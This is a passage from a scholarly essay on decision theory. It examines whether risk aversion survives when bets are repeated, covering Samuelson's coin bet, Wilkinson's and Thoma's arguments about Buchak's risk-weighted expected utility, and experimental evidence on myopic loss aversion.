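But that number can be more than a hundred. Suppose an agent's utility from a gain or loss of x dollars is 200(1 − e^(−x/200)) up to a gain of $400, and each further dollar adds 0.135. Her absolute risk aversion is 0.005 up to that point and zero beyond it. One coin bet lowers her expected utility by 1.7 and two lower it by 3.3, so she refuses either offer. A hundred bets raise it by about 340, because she will almost certainly gain well over $400 and each dollar beyond that point adds the same utility,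 so she accepts a hundred, but she refuses three hundred.

This utility function is artificial, but it shows that an agent whose risk aversion never rises with wealth can give all three of the colleague's answers. Her answers would stay the same if the change at $400 were slightly gradual, so that her risk aversion fell throughout. Whelan concludes that decreasing absolute risk aversion strengthens Samuelson's theorem, contrary to the warning in Samuelson's footnote. His proof doesn't support so broad a conclusion, and the footnote is correct. The agent in the example would accept a single toss if she were about $255 richer, which is the kind of case Samuelson had in mind.

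Whelan has a better argument against the colleague's refusal of the single toss. Someone with $10,001 and constant relative risk aversion refuses one toss only if her coefficient of risk aversion is above 48, and refuses a hundred only if it is above 8.5. Both figures are far higher than the usual estimates. Someone with a coefficient between them accepts the single toss and refuses the hundred, which is the opposite of the colleague's answers.

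The option to stop makes a series of bets more attractive. Whelan cites Christian Gollier, who showed in 1996 that an agent with decreasing absolute risk aversion may accept a bet as part of such a series even if she would refuse it alone. With a coefficient of 2, an agent needs wealth of $401 to accept one coin bet and $435 to commit to two. If she can decide about the second toss after seeing the first, she needs only $376, because she can continue after a win and stop after a loss. Samuelson's colleague had to commit to all hundred tosses, so the option to stop cannot explain his answer.

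### A theorem that needs another condition

Theorem 1 in Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* is much more general. It applies to any two options and any agent with an increasing utility function whose absolute risk aversion either strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth. Once n is large enough, the agent prefers n repetitions of the option with the higher expected value.

The coin bet provides a counterexample. Let v be the agent's gain or loss in hundreds of dollars, so that the bet has an even chance of +2 or −1, and let her utility be

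u(v) = v − e^(−v).

Her absolute risk aversion is 1/(1 + eᵛ), which falls strictly as she gets richer. If she refuses, her utility is −1. If she accepts n coin bets, her expected utility is

n/2 − mⁿ, where m = ½e^(−2) + ½e ≈ 1.427.

One bet gives her an expected utility of −0.93, which is higher than the −1 she gets by refusing, so she accepts it. Two bets give −1.04, three give −1.40 and ten give about −30. The exponential term grows faster than n/2, so she refuses two or more bets, although each bet has a positive expected value.

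Wilkinson's proof mishandles the worst case. It replaces the n bets with a less attractive gamble, which yields the worst possible total with a small probability δ and otherwise nearly the expected total. It then makes δ so small that the worst total no longer seems to matter. But in this example that total is −n, with utility −n − eⁿ. The inequality in the proof shows only that δ can shrink in proportion to 1/n, which is far too slow. Even the true probability of losing every toss, 1/2ⁿ, is not small enough, because eⁿ/2ⁿ grows without limit.

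The theorem therefore needs a condition on how fast utility falls as wealth falls. Hammarlid's condition is enough for choices between a bet and nothing. If the agent's utility were v − e^(−0.4v), m would be about 0.97 and she would accept any number of coin bets.

Comparing two options also requires a condition on risk aversion at high levels of wealth, even if neither option can result in a loss. Suppose an agent's utility is −e^(−v) − e^(−2v), where v is now the number of units of good she obtains. Her absolute risk aversion falls strictly from 5/3 at v = 0 towards 1. If she takes the thin-edge bet n times, she has a 0.99ⁿ chance of ending with nothing. If she takes the certain unit each time, she gets n units, and the most utility she could gain beyond that shrinks roughly as e^(−n), which is much faster than 0.99ⁿ. She therefore refuses the thin-edge bet in any number. Hellwig's condition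 excludes her because her absolute risk aversion does not approach zero as her wealth grows.

These corrections do not undermine Wilkinson's main conclusion that risk aversion can persist in the long run. They add to the list of agents who never come to agree with expected value, however many times the bet is repeated. Other agents prefer to take the thin-edge bet if they can take it enough times. Wilkinson calculates that this means more than 2,540 times for an agent with square-root utility, and at least 5,060 for an agent whose utility is ln(v + 1).

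## How people choose when a bet is repeated

Expected utility theory allows some agents to refuse one coin bet but accept a hundred of them, but it doesn't predict how common such agents are. Psychologists and economists have made similar offers to many people, usually with imaginary money.

Redelmeier and Tversky (1992), in *On the Framing of Multiple Prospects*, asked about a bet with an even chance of winning $2,000 or losing $500. 45% of people would play once, but 63% of students would play five times. Other students saw the same five plays as a single gamble, with the probability of each possible total, including a 3% chance of losing $2,500, and 83% of them accepted. Redelmeier and Tversky also found that physicians chose differently when considering cases one by one than when considering the broader picture.

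Klos (2013), in *Myopic loss aversion*, repeated the five-play comparison in euros with 135 German students. In one group, 75% accepted the offer of five plays. In the other, 92% accepted when the offer was presented as a list of possible totals.

Benartzi and Thaler (1999), in *Risk Aversion or Myopia?*, offered longer series to three groups:

| Group and bet | Accepted one bet | Accepted 100 bets | Accepted 100 after seeing the chances of each total |
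|---|---|---|---|
| First group: win $100 or lose $50 | 64% | 75% | 86% |
| Second group: win $20 or lose $10 | 66% | 43% | 90% |
| Third group: win $20 or lose $10 | 77% | 50% | 83% |

All three bets have the same odds and two-to-one payoff as Samuelson's. In two of the groups, people were less willing to take a hundred bets than one, the opposite of his colleague's preference. But in every group, far more people accepted the hundred bets when they could see what the total was likely to be.

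### Judging each bet separately

One explanation is loss aversion, which Rabin also favoured. If every dollar lost counts 2.5 times as much to an agent as a dollar gained, one coin bet scores −25 and she refuses it. If she considers the total from two bets, she has a 25% chance of winning $400, a 50% chance of winning $100 and a 25% chance of losing $200. The score is

¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.5 × 200 = +25,

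and she accepts. In the middle case, the win covers the loss before she applies the extra weight. If she instead scores each bet separately and adds the results, she gets −50 and refuses.

| Number of coin bets | Score when judged together | Score when judged one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25 | −25 |
| 2 | +25 | −50 |
| 10 | +444 | −250 |
| 100 | almost +5,000 | −2,500 |

Benartzi and Thaler introduced the term *myopic loss aversion* to explain why stocks had earned so much more than bonds. It means loss aversion combined with frequent evaluation of results. Stocks often lose money over a year but seldom over several decades, so a loss-averse investor who checks her portfolio every year will find them unattractive even if she is saving for retirement. In their simulations, the extra return on stocks was about what such an investor would demand.

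An agent refuses a single coin bet only if losses count more than twice as much as gains, and refuses two judged together only if losses count more than three times as much. Samuelson's colleague refused both, so he either had a stronger aversion to losses than the agent in the table or judged each bet in a short series separately. A common estimate of the weight on losses is 2.25, but Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, use 1.6 as closer to the evidence. At 1.6, the single coin bet scores +20, so the agent accepts it.

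### Does seeing results less often make people bolder?

Gneezy and Potters tested the explanation in 1997 by varying how often people saw their results. In each of nine rounds, participants received some money and chose how much of it to bet. They had a one-third chance of winning 2.5 times their stake and otherwise lost it. One group chose a bet and saw the result every round. The other group did so only every three rounds, and its members bet more.

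Simple loss aversion can produce this difference. If losses count 1.5 times as much as gains, a $100 stake scores about −17 in one round, but staking $100 in each of three rounds scores about +6 when the rounds are judged together. If losses count 2.5 times as much, both scores are negative.

Later results have been mixed. Klos reports that Moher and Koehler reproduced the effect in 2010 when the gamble was the same in every round, but not when the gambles were only similar. Another team found no effect among 755 adolescents. Beshears and colleagues paid participants more than $200,000 in total and found no sign of myopic loss aversion when gains and losses were closer to those of real investments.

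Schwaiger and colleagues suspected that most earlier experiments were too small to detect a weaker effect. They ran large preregistered experiments with students in the Netherlands and Austria, and found the effect in every condition, including those with smaller gains and losses, longer series and compounding. The effect also held up across more than 10,000 ways of analysing the data. This is good evidence that the effect is real among students in this kind of experiment, although it doesn't explain why Beshears and colleagues found no effect.

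A simpler possible explanation than myopic loss aversion is that people dislike a high probability of losing, whatever the amount. This probability also falls when they look at several rounds together. In *Why does myopia decrease the willingness to invest?*, Zeisberger, Langer and Weber (2012) designed gambles to separate the two explanations, and their results favoured myopic loss aversion.

It is less clear that people have a stable aversion to losses at all. Refusing Redelmeier and Tversky's single bet would require weighting losses more than four times as heavily as gains, yet 55% of people refused it. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) reports that 78% took this bet when asked to choose between it and $0 for certain.

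In a further experiment with real money, Ert and Erev offered Israeli students an even chance of winning or losing 10 shekels, about $2.70. When they described the amount as 1,000 agoras, 32% of students agreed to play when simply asked whether they wanted to, and 49% chose the bet when the alternative was zero for certain. When they described it as 10 shekels, the figures were 53% and 52%. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, also argue that the apparent aversion to small losses comes from features of the task, such as listing losses in increasing order. If so, loss aversion may explain refusals of large bets better than refusals of small ones.

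### Misjudging the total

Someone who does consider the total may still refuse a good series because she overestimates the chance of a loss. Benartzi and Thaler described 150 plays of a bet with a 90% chance of winning 10 cents and a 10% chance of losing 50 cents. The expected total is a gain of $6, and the chance of an overall loss is 0.3%, but participants estimated that chance at 24% on average. 49% of students accepted the 150 plays, while 90% accepted a single gamble with the same distribution of totals.

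In *Investment decisions and time horizon*, Klos, Weber and Weber (2005) asked business graduate students to value four gambles that they would play once, five times or 50 times. The students generally preferred more plays, even though they overestimated both the chance of an overall loss and the average size of such a loss. They correctly saw that the spread of the total grows with the number of plays.

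But they also wrongly thought that the total became more likely to fall within a fixed distance of its expected value as bets were added. It becomes less likely. A single coin bet always ends within $500 of its expected value, but the total of a hundred bets does so only about 24% of the time. Samuelson accused his colleague of this fallacy. It makes a long series look safer than it is, whereas overestimating the chance of a loss makes it look more dangerous.

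*A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014) focuses on the overestimated losses. It starts from an experiment that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1972. The typical participant thought that a fair coin had about a 1 in 5 chance of landing heads between 45% and 55% of the time, whether it was tossed 10, 100 or 1,000 times. That is roughly right for 10 tosses, but with 1,000 tosses the share of heads is almost certain to fall in that range.

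In the model, a person knows that a coin is fair but predicts the results as if each series of flips had its own chance of heads, averaging 50% across series. Benjamin and colleagues model this imagined chance with a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The smaller its parameter ψ, the more this chance varies. They estimate from experiments that ψ is between 7 and 15. The last column below uses their formula with ψ = 10.

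| Number of coin bets | True chance of overall loss | Chance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 27% |
| 10 | 17% | 25% |
| 100 | about 1 in 2,300 | 16% |

As the number of bets grows, this person's imagined chance of a loss levels off at about 14%. They see independent bets as if they had a correlation of 1/11, so the effective number of bets never seems to exceed 11.

Her mistake alone would not make her refuse a hundred coin bets. If losses count 2.5 times as much as gains, the hundred bets still score about +4,470 when she judges them together. Benjamin and colleagues calculate that losses would have to count about 15 times as much as gains before she refused, and more than 32,000 times as much before someone with correct beliefs did. They conclude that disbelief in the law of large numbers explains much of the reluctance that Benartzi and Thaler found, but that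 some other bias must also be involved. Judging the bets one at a time is an obvious candidate, since it makes the score negative whenever losses count more than twice as much as gains.

Showing people the distribution of totals can't separate these explanations, because it both corrects their estimates and draws their attention to the total. To separate them, Klos asked some students what guaranteed amount they would value as much as five plays of Redelmeier and Tversky's bet. Those who saw only the description of the bet gave an average of €2,988, and those who saw the list of totals gave €2,954. Over 90% of both groups named a positive amount, so the difference in acceptance had disappeared too. The students who saw only the description had no help with the probabilities, so for a short series the main problem seems to be that people don't think about the total unless prompted.

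Misjudging returns matters more over long periods. Benartzi and Thaler asked university staff to divide their retirement savings between stocks and bonds. Staff who saw a chart of one-year returns put 42% into stocks, and those who saw 30-year returns put in 82%. When Klos repeated this with German students, the figures were 58% and 65%, a much smaller difference. He also asked some students to estimate what each investment would earn over 30 years. Only 49% of those with the one-year chart gave reasonable estimates, against 70% of those with the 30-year chart. Students with reasonable estimates put about 75% into stocks, and the others put in less than 55%. So difficulty with the arithmetic probably explains part of what looks like myopic loss aversion in this experiment.

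### Gambles that cannot lose money

Repetition also changes choices when no bet can lose money. Many people prefer $60 for certain to an 80% chance of $100, but prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 25% chance of $60. This pair of preferences violates expected utility theory. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that $60 has more than 0.8 times the utility of $100, and the second implies that it has less.

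Keren and Wagenaar (1987), in *Violation of utility theory in unique and repeated gambles*, tested whether people still choose this way when they can play many times. In one experiment, which used a 99% chance in place of certainty, the inconsistency appeared when people would play once but not when they would play ten times. In another, which included gambles with very small chances of winning, it disappeared when people would play 100 times. In both experiments, repetition mainly led more people to choose the option with the higher expected value when the chances of winning were large.

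This result has not held up well. In *The persistence of common-ratio effects in multiple-play decisions*, DeKay, Schley and colleagues (2016) ran seven experiments in which 2,391 participants considered gambles played 1, 10 or 100 times. In the six experiments where each person answered both questions, 56% gave the inconsistent pair of answers for one play and 48% did so for 10 or 100. For the gambles with small chances, the figure fell from 61% to 47%. Real money, skill with numbers and prompts to think about the long run made no reliable difference. After combining their data with the earlier experiments, DeKay and colleagues concluded that repetition reduces the inconsistency but does not remove it.

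The repeated choices are strange even apart from the inconsistency. At least 48% of these participants chose the certain $60, or a smaller version of it, on every play. Taking $60 on each of 100 plays yields $6,000, whereas taking the 80% chance of $100 each time yields $8,000 on average, with only about a 1 in 770,000 chance of less than $6,000. It is hard to see how caution about the total could justify giving up the extra money, so these participants were probably thinking about a single play.

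In *Adaptive Information Search and Decision Making over Single and Repeated Plays*, Wulff, Hills and Hertwig (2012) used gambles much like the long shot. In one problem, participants chose between a 5% chance of 34 and a certain 1. They learned the odds by drawing samples on a computer. One group received 100 times the result of a single draw, and another received the sum of 100 draws, so each option had the same expected payment in both groups. The risky option has a 5% chance of paying more than the certain one with a single draw, but an 88% chance with 100.

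People facing 100 draws chose the option with the higher expected value more often and took more samples before deciding. The analysis covers only 82 of the 124 participants, because Wulff and colleagues excluded those who chose erratically or did not sample both options. Still, the change in behaviour makes sense for someone who wants a good chance of coming out ahead.

### Which refusals are mistakes

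Some of these refusals clearly rest on a factual error. A student who turns down 150 ten-cent bets because she thinks she has a 24% chance of losing money, and accepts them once she learns that the chance is 0.3%, was wrong about the odds. She can recognize this mistake without changing her attitude to risk.

It is harder to say whether judging bets one at a time is a mistake. If an investor suffers each time she sees a loss, two losses may hurt her beyond their effect on her final wealth, and she might do well to look less often. But Samuelson's colleague would have heard only the overall result of his hundred tosses, so it would have been a mistake for him to add up disappointments over single tosses that he would never have felt.

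Other refusals involve no visible error. Someone who declines a single coin bet usually knows that the chance of losing is 50%. Between 10% and 17% of the people in Benartzi and Thaler's three groups refused a hundred bets even when a chart showed them the chance of each possible total. They may have distrusted the offer or misread the chart, but the experiments don't show that they did.

Benjamin's *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* tests whether people stand by their choices. In a survey about hypothetical retirement investments, 601 Cornell students saw where their answers conflicted with the axioms of expected utility theory and could revise them. On average, the revised answers were more consistent with the axioms and less risk-averse, which suggests that many of the original answers were errors by the students' own standards. This inference assumes that people's reconsidered choices are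 closer to what they really want. Someone who rejects the independence axiom, as Buchak does, would also deny that every conflict with the axioms needs correcting.

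## Whether a lifetime of choices makes risk aversion pointless

Buchak's risk-weighted theory allows someone with correct beliefs to refuse one coin bet but accept a hundred. Few people are ever offered a hundred coin bets, but everyone makes many small risky choices over a lifetime. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019), the philosopher Johanna Thoma argues that an agent who takes all these choices into account will treat each small bet almost exactly as expected utility theory recommends. If she is right, Buchak's theory makes little practical difference to small risks. Wilkinson replies that many exceptions remain. Some published figures in this debate are wrong, and correcting them changes the strength of each argument.

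### How the theory values a bet

List a bet's possible outcomes from worst to best as x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and let Pⱼ be the probability of getting xⱼ or something better. The bet's risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃) × [u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … .

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is her chance of getting at least that much. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and if r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Buchak suggests thinking of r as dividing concern among one's possible future selves, where a cautious agent gives more weight to those who do badly.

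The economist John Quiggin proposed the same formula in 1982. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, notes that Quiggin wanted to describe how people choose, while Buchak wants to say how they may rationally choose.

The function p², which Buchak often uses as an example, has a simple meaning when utility is linear. If you draw two independent results from a bet, the chance that both are at least x is the square of the chance that one is. So the agent values a bet at the expected smaller of two independent draws, a quantity that Eeckhoudt and Laeven (2016), in *Dual Moments and Risk Attitudes*, call the "miniance". The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them, so

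REU = expected value − ½ × average gap between two draws.

For one coin bet, both draws win with probability ¼, so the value is ¼ × 200 − ¾ × 100 = −25. For two bets it is

−200 + (¾)² × 300 + (¼)² × 300 = −12.5,

and for three it is

−300 + [(⅞)² + (½)² + (⅛)²] × 300 ≈ 9.4.

The agent therefore refuses one or two coin bets but accepts three or more. Samuelson's colleague similarly refused a single bet but said he would take a hundred.

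For n coin bets, the numbers of wins in two independent series differ on average by n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways of choosing n things from 2n. Each extra win is worth $300, so the value of the series is

50n − 150n × C(2n, n)/4ⁿ,

or roughly 50n − 84.6√n when n is large.

| Number of coin bets | Expected total | Value with r(p) = p² | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −$25 | −$25 |
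| 2 | $100 | −$12.50 | −$6.25 |
| 3 | $150 | $9.38 | $3.13 |
| 10 | $500 | $236 | $23.57 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $4,155 | $41.55 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $47,324 | $47.32 |

For a hundred bets, C(200, 100)/4¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05635, so the deduction for risk is $845.23 and the bets are worth $4,154.77 to the agent. Thoma gives $4,004.56. The correction slightly helps her argument, because it brings the agent's valuation closer to the expected value of $5,000.

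### A plan for a lifetime

Thoma's argument has five steps:

1. Each small risky choice belongs to a long series of risky choices that the agent will make during her life.
2. A rational agent makes each choice as she would if she considered the whole series.
3. She chooses the best plan for the series and keeps to it.
4. In a long series, the plan with the highest risk-weighted expected utility nearly maximises expected utility.
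5. So she treats small bets almost exactly as an expected-utility maximiser does, and the theory offers no real alternative for small stakes.

Thoma illustrates the series with everyday choices. You can cycle to work and arrive on time, or take an unreliable train that may make you late or leave you time for coffee. For lunch, you can go to a restaurant that is reliably bland or to one where the food may be great or unpleasant. You will probably decide about each lunch separately, even though you may well eat a hundred of them.

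The argument for considering the whole series comes from an older debate about how much detail a decision problem should include. A *grand-world* decision problem includes everything that could affect the agent's choice. The philosopher James Joyce holds that a decision based on a simpler description is rational only if the agent has good reason to think she would choose the same way in the grand-world problem. An expected-utility maximiser with linear utility can judge independent bets one at a time, because the value of a package of bets is the sum of their individual values.

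This is not true of an agent with r(p) = p². Her first coin bet lowers the value of her package by $25, but her second raises it by $12.50. Suppose the train and the risky restaurant have the same odds and utilities as the coin bet. If she plans two mornings together, she cycles on both, but if she plans three, she takes the train every time. If she plans both travel and lunch for two days, she takes all four risks. Her choices when she plans a short way ahead are therefore not a reliable guide to what she would choose if she planned further ahead.

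*Resolute choice* means choosing the best plan for a whole series and keeping to it. Suppose Samuelson's colleague has r(p) = p² and can take one coin bet a day for a hundred days, learning the results only at the end. Accepting every bet is worth $4,154.77 to him, so he does so if he is resolute.

The main rival is *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts her own later choices and picks the best option given those predictions. She treats every decision as the start of a new problem. On the hundredth day, a sophisticated colleague would see a single bet worth −$25 and refuse it. Knowing this, he would also see only a single bet on the ninety-ninth day, and so on back to the first. He would therefore refuse all hundred bets, although he would pay up to $4,154.77 to anyone who could commit him to accepting them. A resolute agent can accept all hundred without paying for such a commitment,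 which is one of Thoma's main reasons for assuming resolute choice. Several defenders of alternatives to expected utility theory, including the philosopher Edward McClennen, also favour resolute choice.

Critics object that a resolute agent may have to act against her preferences. On the last day, the colleague must accept a bet that he would rather refuse on its own. Thoma thinks this can still be a good way of pursuing his goals, and points out that investors often keep to long-term plans even though they could sell at any time. She also argues that a sophisticated agent may accept the bets if the series has no known end, because there is no last choice to reason back from. But the agent has a reason to accept this bet only if she expects to accept later ones. Otherwise the bet is again worth −$25, and she refuses it.

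Thoma's conclusion is compatible with being cautious about large gambles because each extra dollar is worth less to the agent than the last. But Rabin's results imply that this kind of caution should be slight for small bets, so in practice the agent would be close to risk-neutral about them.

### How long the series must be

Wilkinson's Theorem 2 supports Thoma's claim about long series. If an agent has linear utility and a continuous risk function, and one option has a higher expected value than another, she will prefer repeating it once the number of repetitions is large enough. To see why, let μ be a bet's expected value and m its worst result. By the law of large numbers, the total from n bets is at least n(μ − ε) with probability 1 − δ, where ε and δ can be as small as we like if n is large. The value of the series is therefore at least

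n × [m + r(1 − δ) × (μ − ε − m)].

Since r is continuous, r(1 − δ) approaches 1, and the value per bet approaches μ. The assumption of linear utility matters because setting r(p) = p gives expected utility theory, under which Wilkinson's similar Theorem 1 fails for some curved utility functions.

The theorem has to assume that r is continuous to exclude maximin, for which r jumps from 0 to 1 when p reaches 1. Easwaran extends Buchak's theory to agents who give infinite weight to the worst outcome but still care about the others. Like an agent who follows maximin, such an agent refuses the coin bets however many are offered.

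The theorem does not say how many repetitions an agent needs. For r(p) = p², the bell curve gives a simple estimate. Two independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s differ by 2s/√π on average, so n bets are worth about

nμ − σ√(n/π).

This is positive when n is greater than (σ/μ)²/π. The earlier formula for the number of bets needed to make a gain probable gives the same threshold when the required confidence is only about 71%.

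| Bet | Bell-curve estimate of the repetitions needed | Number at which the agent first accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Coin bet | 2.9 | 3 |
| Long shot | 24 | 22 |
| Thin-edge bet | 321,000 | about 321,000 |

The thin-edge bet comes from Wilkinson's paper, where each unit of good is a person cured of blindness. A donor can spend $50 on surgery for trachoma, an eye infection, and cure one person for certain. She can instead give the money to a charity that lobbies governments to fund clean water, with a 1% chance of saving 101 people from blindness. With r(p) = p², a single lobbying gift is worth 101 × (0.01)² = 0.0101 cures to her, so she chooses the surgery.

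To this donor, 10,000 lobbying gifts are worth about 9,533, less than the 10,000 that the surgeries are worth. The expected total from the gifts is 10,100, but she must subtract something for risk. The standard deviation of one gift is 10.05, so n gifts are worth about 1.01n − 5.67√n, which gives 10,100 − 567 = 9,533. Wilkinson reports that the gifts are worth about 10,100 and that the donor already prefers lobbying when she makes 11 gifts, but neither figure is right.

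With 11 gifts, a single series has a 10.5% chance of at least one success, so the chance that two independent series each have at least one is about 1.1%. The smaller of the two results is therefore usually zero, and the gifts are worth only about 1.1 cures.

| Number of gifts | Value of surgery | Expected cures from lobbying | Value of lobbying with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
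| 11 | 11 | 11.11 | 1.1 |
| 600 | 600 | 606 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9,533 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 99,207 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,010,000 | 1,004,330 |

She starts to prefer lobbying when 0.01n exceeds 5.67√n, at about 321,000 gifts. She would have to give 11 times a day for eighty years to make that many. Wilkinson also puts the number at 55 for an agent with r(p) = p⁴, who values a bet at the smallest of four draws, and at well over 1,000 for an agent with r(p) = p⁵. The same kind of calculation gives about 1.07 million and 1.36 million, respectively.

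Wilkinson's figures for expected-utility maximisers hold up. The total from n thin-edge bets has a mean of 1.01n, and its variance divided by the square of the mean is about 99/n. For an agent with square-root utility, a Taylor expansion shows that the spread lowers expected utility by a fraction equal to about one eighth of this ratio, or 12.4/n. The higher mean raises her utility by about 0.5%. The two effects balance at roughly 2,500 bets, and including the smaller terms gives Wilkinson's 2,540. With logarithmic utility, the spread lowers expected utility by about 49.5/n and the higher mean adds ln 1.01, or 0.00995. These balance at about 5,000 bets, close to his exact figure of 5,060.

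So as the number of bets n grows, risk aversion fades much more slowly for the agent with r(p) = p² than for either of these agents, although Wilkinson's figures made it seem to fade much faster. Her deduction per bet shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, whereas the relative amount the other two deduct for the spread shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The correction strengthens Wilkinson's case. He concedes that a moderately risk-averse person who gives often may have to prefer lobbying, and defends choosing surgery by supposing that donors have more extreme attitudes to risk. He doesn't need that assumption, because a donor with r(p) = p² who makes 600 gifts, one a month for fifty years, still chooses surgery. If these are the only risks she considers, she values giving them all to surgery at 600 cures and giving them all to lobbying at 469.

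The correction shows that a lifetime can be far too short for the fourth step of Thoma's argument. The argument works well for the coin bet, where three repetitions are enough, but poorly for a bet with a small edge and a wide spread of outcomes. She could reply that when the edge is small, the disagreement matters little. By choosing surgery 600 times, the donor gives up an expected six cures out of 606. This is a fair point about how much the choice matters, but the right choice still differs between the two theories on all 600 occasions.

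### Exceptions that repetition does not remove

Some of Wilkinson's exceptions do not depend on these figures. One concerns options with equal expected value, such as 1 unit for certain and a coin flip for 2 units or nothing. For an agent with r(p) = p², n flips are worth about n − 0.56√n, which is less than n however many flips there are, so the agent always prefers the certain units. A risk-neutral agent is indifferent.

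This exception is weak on its own, because a risk-neutral agent is also willing to take the certain unit, and exact ties are rare. But options are often nearly equal, and the two agents can then disagree even over many repetitions. If the flip paid 2.02 units instead of 2, the agent with r(p) = p² would need about 3,250 repetitions before she preferred it.

Wilkinson also points out that for any finite number of repetitions, some agents are risk-averse enough to choose differently from someone who maximizes expected value. How risk-averse they have to be depends on the bet. An agent with r(p) = p¹⁰ values a single coin bet at −$99.71, almost the same as an agent who follows maximin. But she values a hundred of them at about $2,700, so she accepts. An agent who refused a hundred coin bets would need a far more cautious risk function than any that Buchak's examples suggest.

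A third exception is that people make some of their most important choices only once. Wilkinson mentions the choice of a career, President Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Katharine McCormick's decision to fund research on the contraceptive pill. He argues that a theory that differs from expected value only in such choices is still a real alternative, because those are the most important to get right. Thoma's conclusion is about small stakes, so both can be correct here, but they disagree about whether such a theory would still be worth having. Wilkinson's view seems more plausible, since nobody would dismiss a moral theory because it agreed with its rivals about everyday matters.

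### Choosing without a fixed plan

An agent who rejects resolute choice may still take more risks because of what she expects to do later. *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (2023) describes someone who prefers $400 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. If she has two such choices and knows that she will take the $400 in the second, her first choice is between $800 for certain and an even chance of $1,400 or $400, and she may now prefer the gamble.

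Square-root utility gives this pattern if she considers only the money still to come. In the last choice, √400 = 20 is more than ½√1,000 ≈ 15.8, so she takes the safe option. In the first, √800 ≈ 28.3 is less than ½√1,400 + ½√400 ≈ 28.7, so she gambles. The guaranteed $400 from the last choice makes losing the first gamble less painful.

Wilkinson shows that something similar happens in Buchak's theory if the later choices are themselves risky. In his example, the agent repeatedly chooses between the thin-edge bet and a 90% chance of 1 unit. With r(p) = p², she takes the 90% chance at the last choice, because it is worth 0.81 to her and the thin-edge bet only 0.01. Earlier in the series, her later choices already make her total uncertain, so the thin-edge bet adds less to the spread than it would at the end. If enough choices remain, she prefers the thin-edge bet. Wilkinson concludes that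 in a long enough series, sophisticated agents will choose the option with the higher expected value in at least the first few choices. But a bell-curve calculation shows that this agent prefers the thin-edge bet only when more than 700,000 choices remain, which is more than she would face in a human lifetime.

Wilkinson also considers *self-predictive choice*, a rule that the philosopher Frank Jackson defends. The agent assigns probabilities to her own later choices and picks whatever is best given that uncertainty. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² can take one coin bet today and another tomorrow, and thinks she will accept tomorrow's with probability q. Then

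- accepting today is worth −25 − 25q + 37.5q², and
- refusing today is worth −100q + 75q².

Accepting is better if q is above about 42%. At q = 50%, for example, accepting is worth −$28.13 and refusing −$31.25. She dislikes both prospects, but today's bet partly offsets the risk she may face tomorrow anyway. Tomorrow, however, she will face a single bet worth −$25 and refuse it. If she realises this today, q is zero and she refuses today's bet as well.

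Under both rules the agent judges her final choice alone, so her full aversion to risk returns for that choice. Wilkinson gives the example of an elderly philanthropist deciding where to leave a fortune, and compares this to the usual advice that investors should hold safer assets as they approach retirement. A resolute agent would not change, because her plan already covers the last choice.

### Choosing how far to look ahead

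Defenders of Buchak's theory could also say that rationality does not settle how many future choices an agent should consider, or whether she must always be resolute. She could then judge a single coin bet on its own and refuse it. Stefánsson accepts that a full defence of Samuelson's colleague would have to justify this short-term view.

Thoma replies that so much freedom would leave the theory with little content. The same agent could accept every bet, refuse every bet or accept only some, depending on how she grouped them. Someone with a very cautious risk function might accept the coin bet because she looks far ahead, while someone bolder might refuse it because she considers each day separately. Buchak intended the risk function to represent a lasting trait, the agent's place between prudence and venturesomeness. Thoma argues that it cannot do this unless the agent also habitually looks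 a certain distance ahead.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs makes the related criticism that agents who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects Briggs's case against the theory and maintains that such agents are rational. But a rational agent can still find it hard to apply her own standards, so this answer does not fully address Thoma's concern about guidance.

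That concern is more serious for some bets than for others. With r(p) = p², an agent offered coin bets chooses differently when she looks three bets ahead instead of two, so an observer who knows only her risk function can predict very little about what she will do. In a series of bets with a thin edge, she makes the same choice whether she looks ahead one bet or 300,000.

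## Whose bets count: one agent, a group or everyone

The number of bets in a series depends on whose bets it includes, as well as on how far ahead an agent looks. Suppose a researcher can spend her career on ordinary work, which does 1 unit of good for certain, or on a long shot, an ambitious project that has a 5% chance of doing 40 units and otherwise achieves nothing. If she takes the long shot, she has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. A funder faces the same choice with each of 200 grants. If it backs 200 independent long shots, it can expect ten successes, and has only a 3% chance of doing less good than it would by paying for ordinary work.

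If both are risk-neutral about the good they do, both should accept however many bets they make, because the project does 2 units of good on average. But suppose both follow Buchak's theory with r(p) = p². The researcher values the project at 40 × 0.05² = 0.1 units and refuses. The funder accepts, since 22 long shots are enough for an agent with this attitude.

The researcher and the funder may also differ in how quickly extra value diminishes for them. If success would bring the researcher 40 times her usual income, and her utility is the square root of her income, she needs a chance of success above 1/√40, or about 16%. A funder that values every cure equally needs only 2.5%, even if it makes a single grant. Further successes can be worth less to a funder too. If all the grants paid for work on the same vaccine, and a second success added nothing, the nth grant would add 2 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ units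 on average. From the 15th grant onwards, this is less than the 1 unit that ordinary work would produce.

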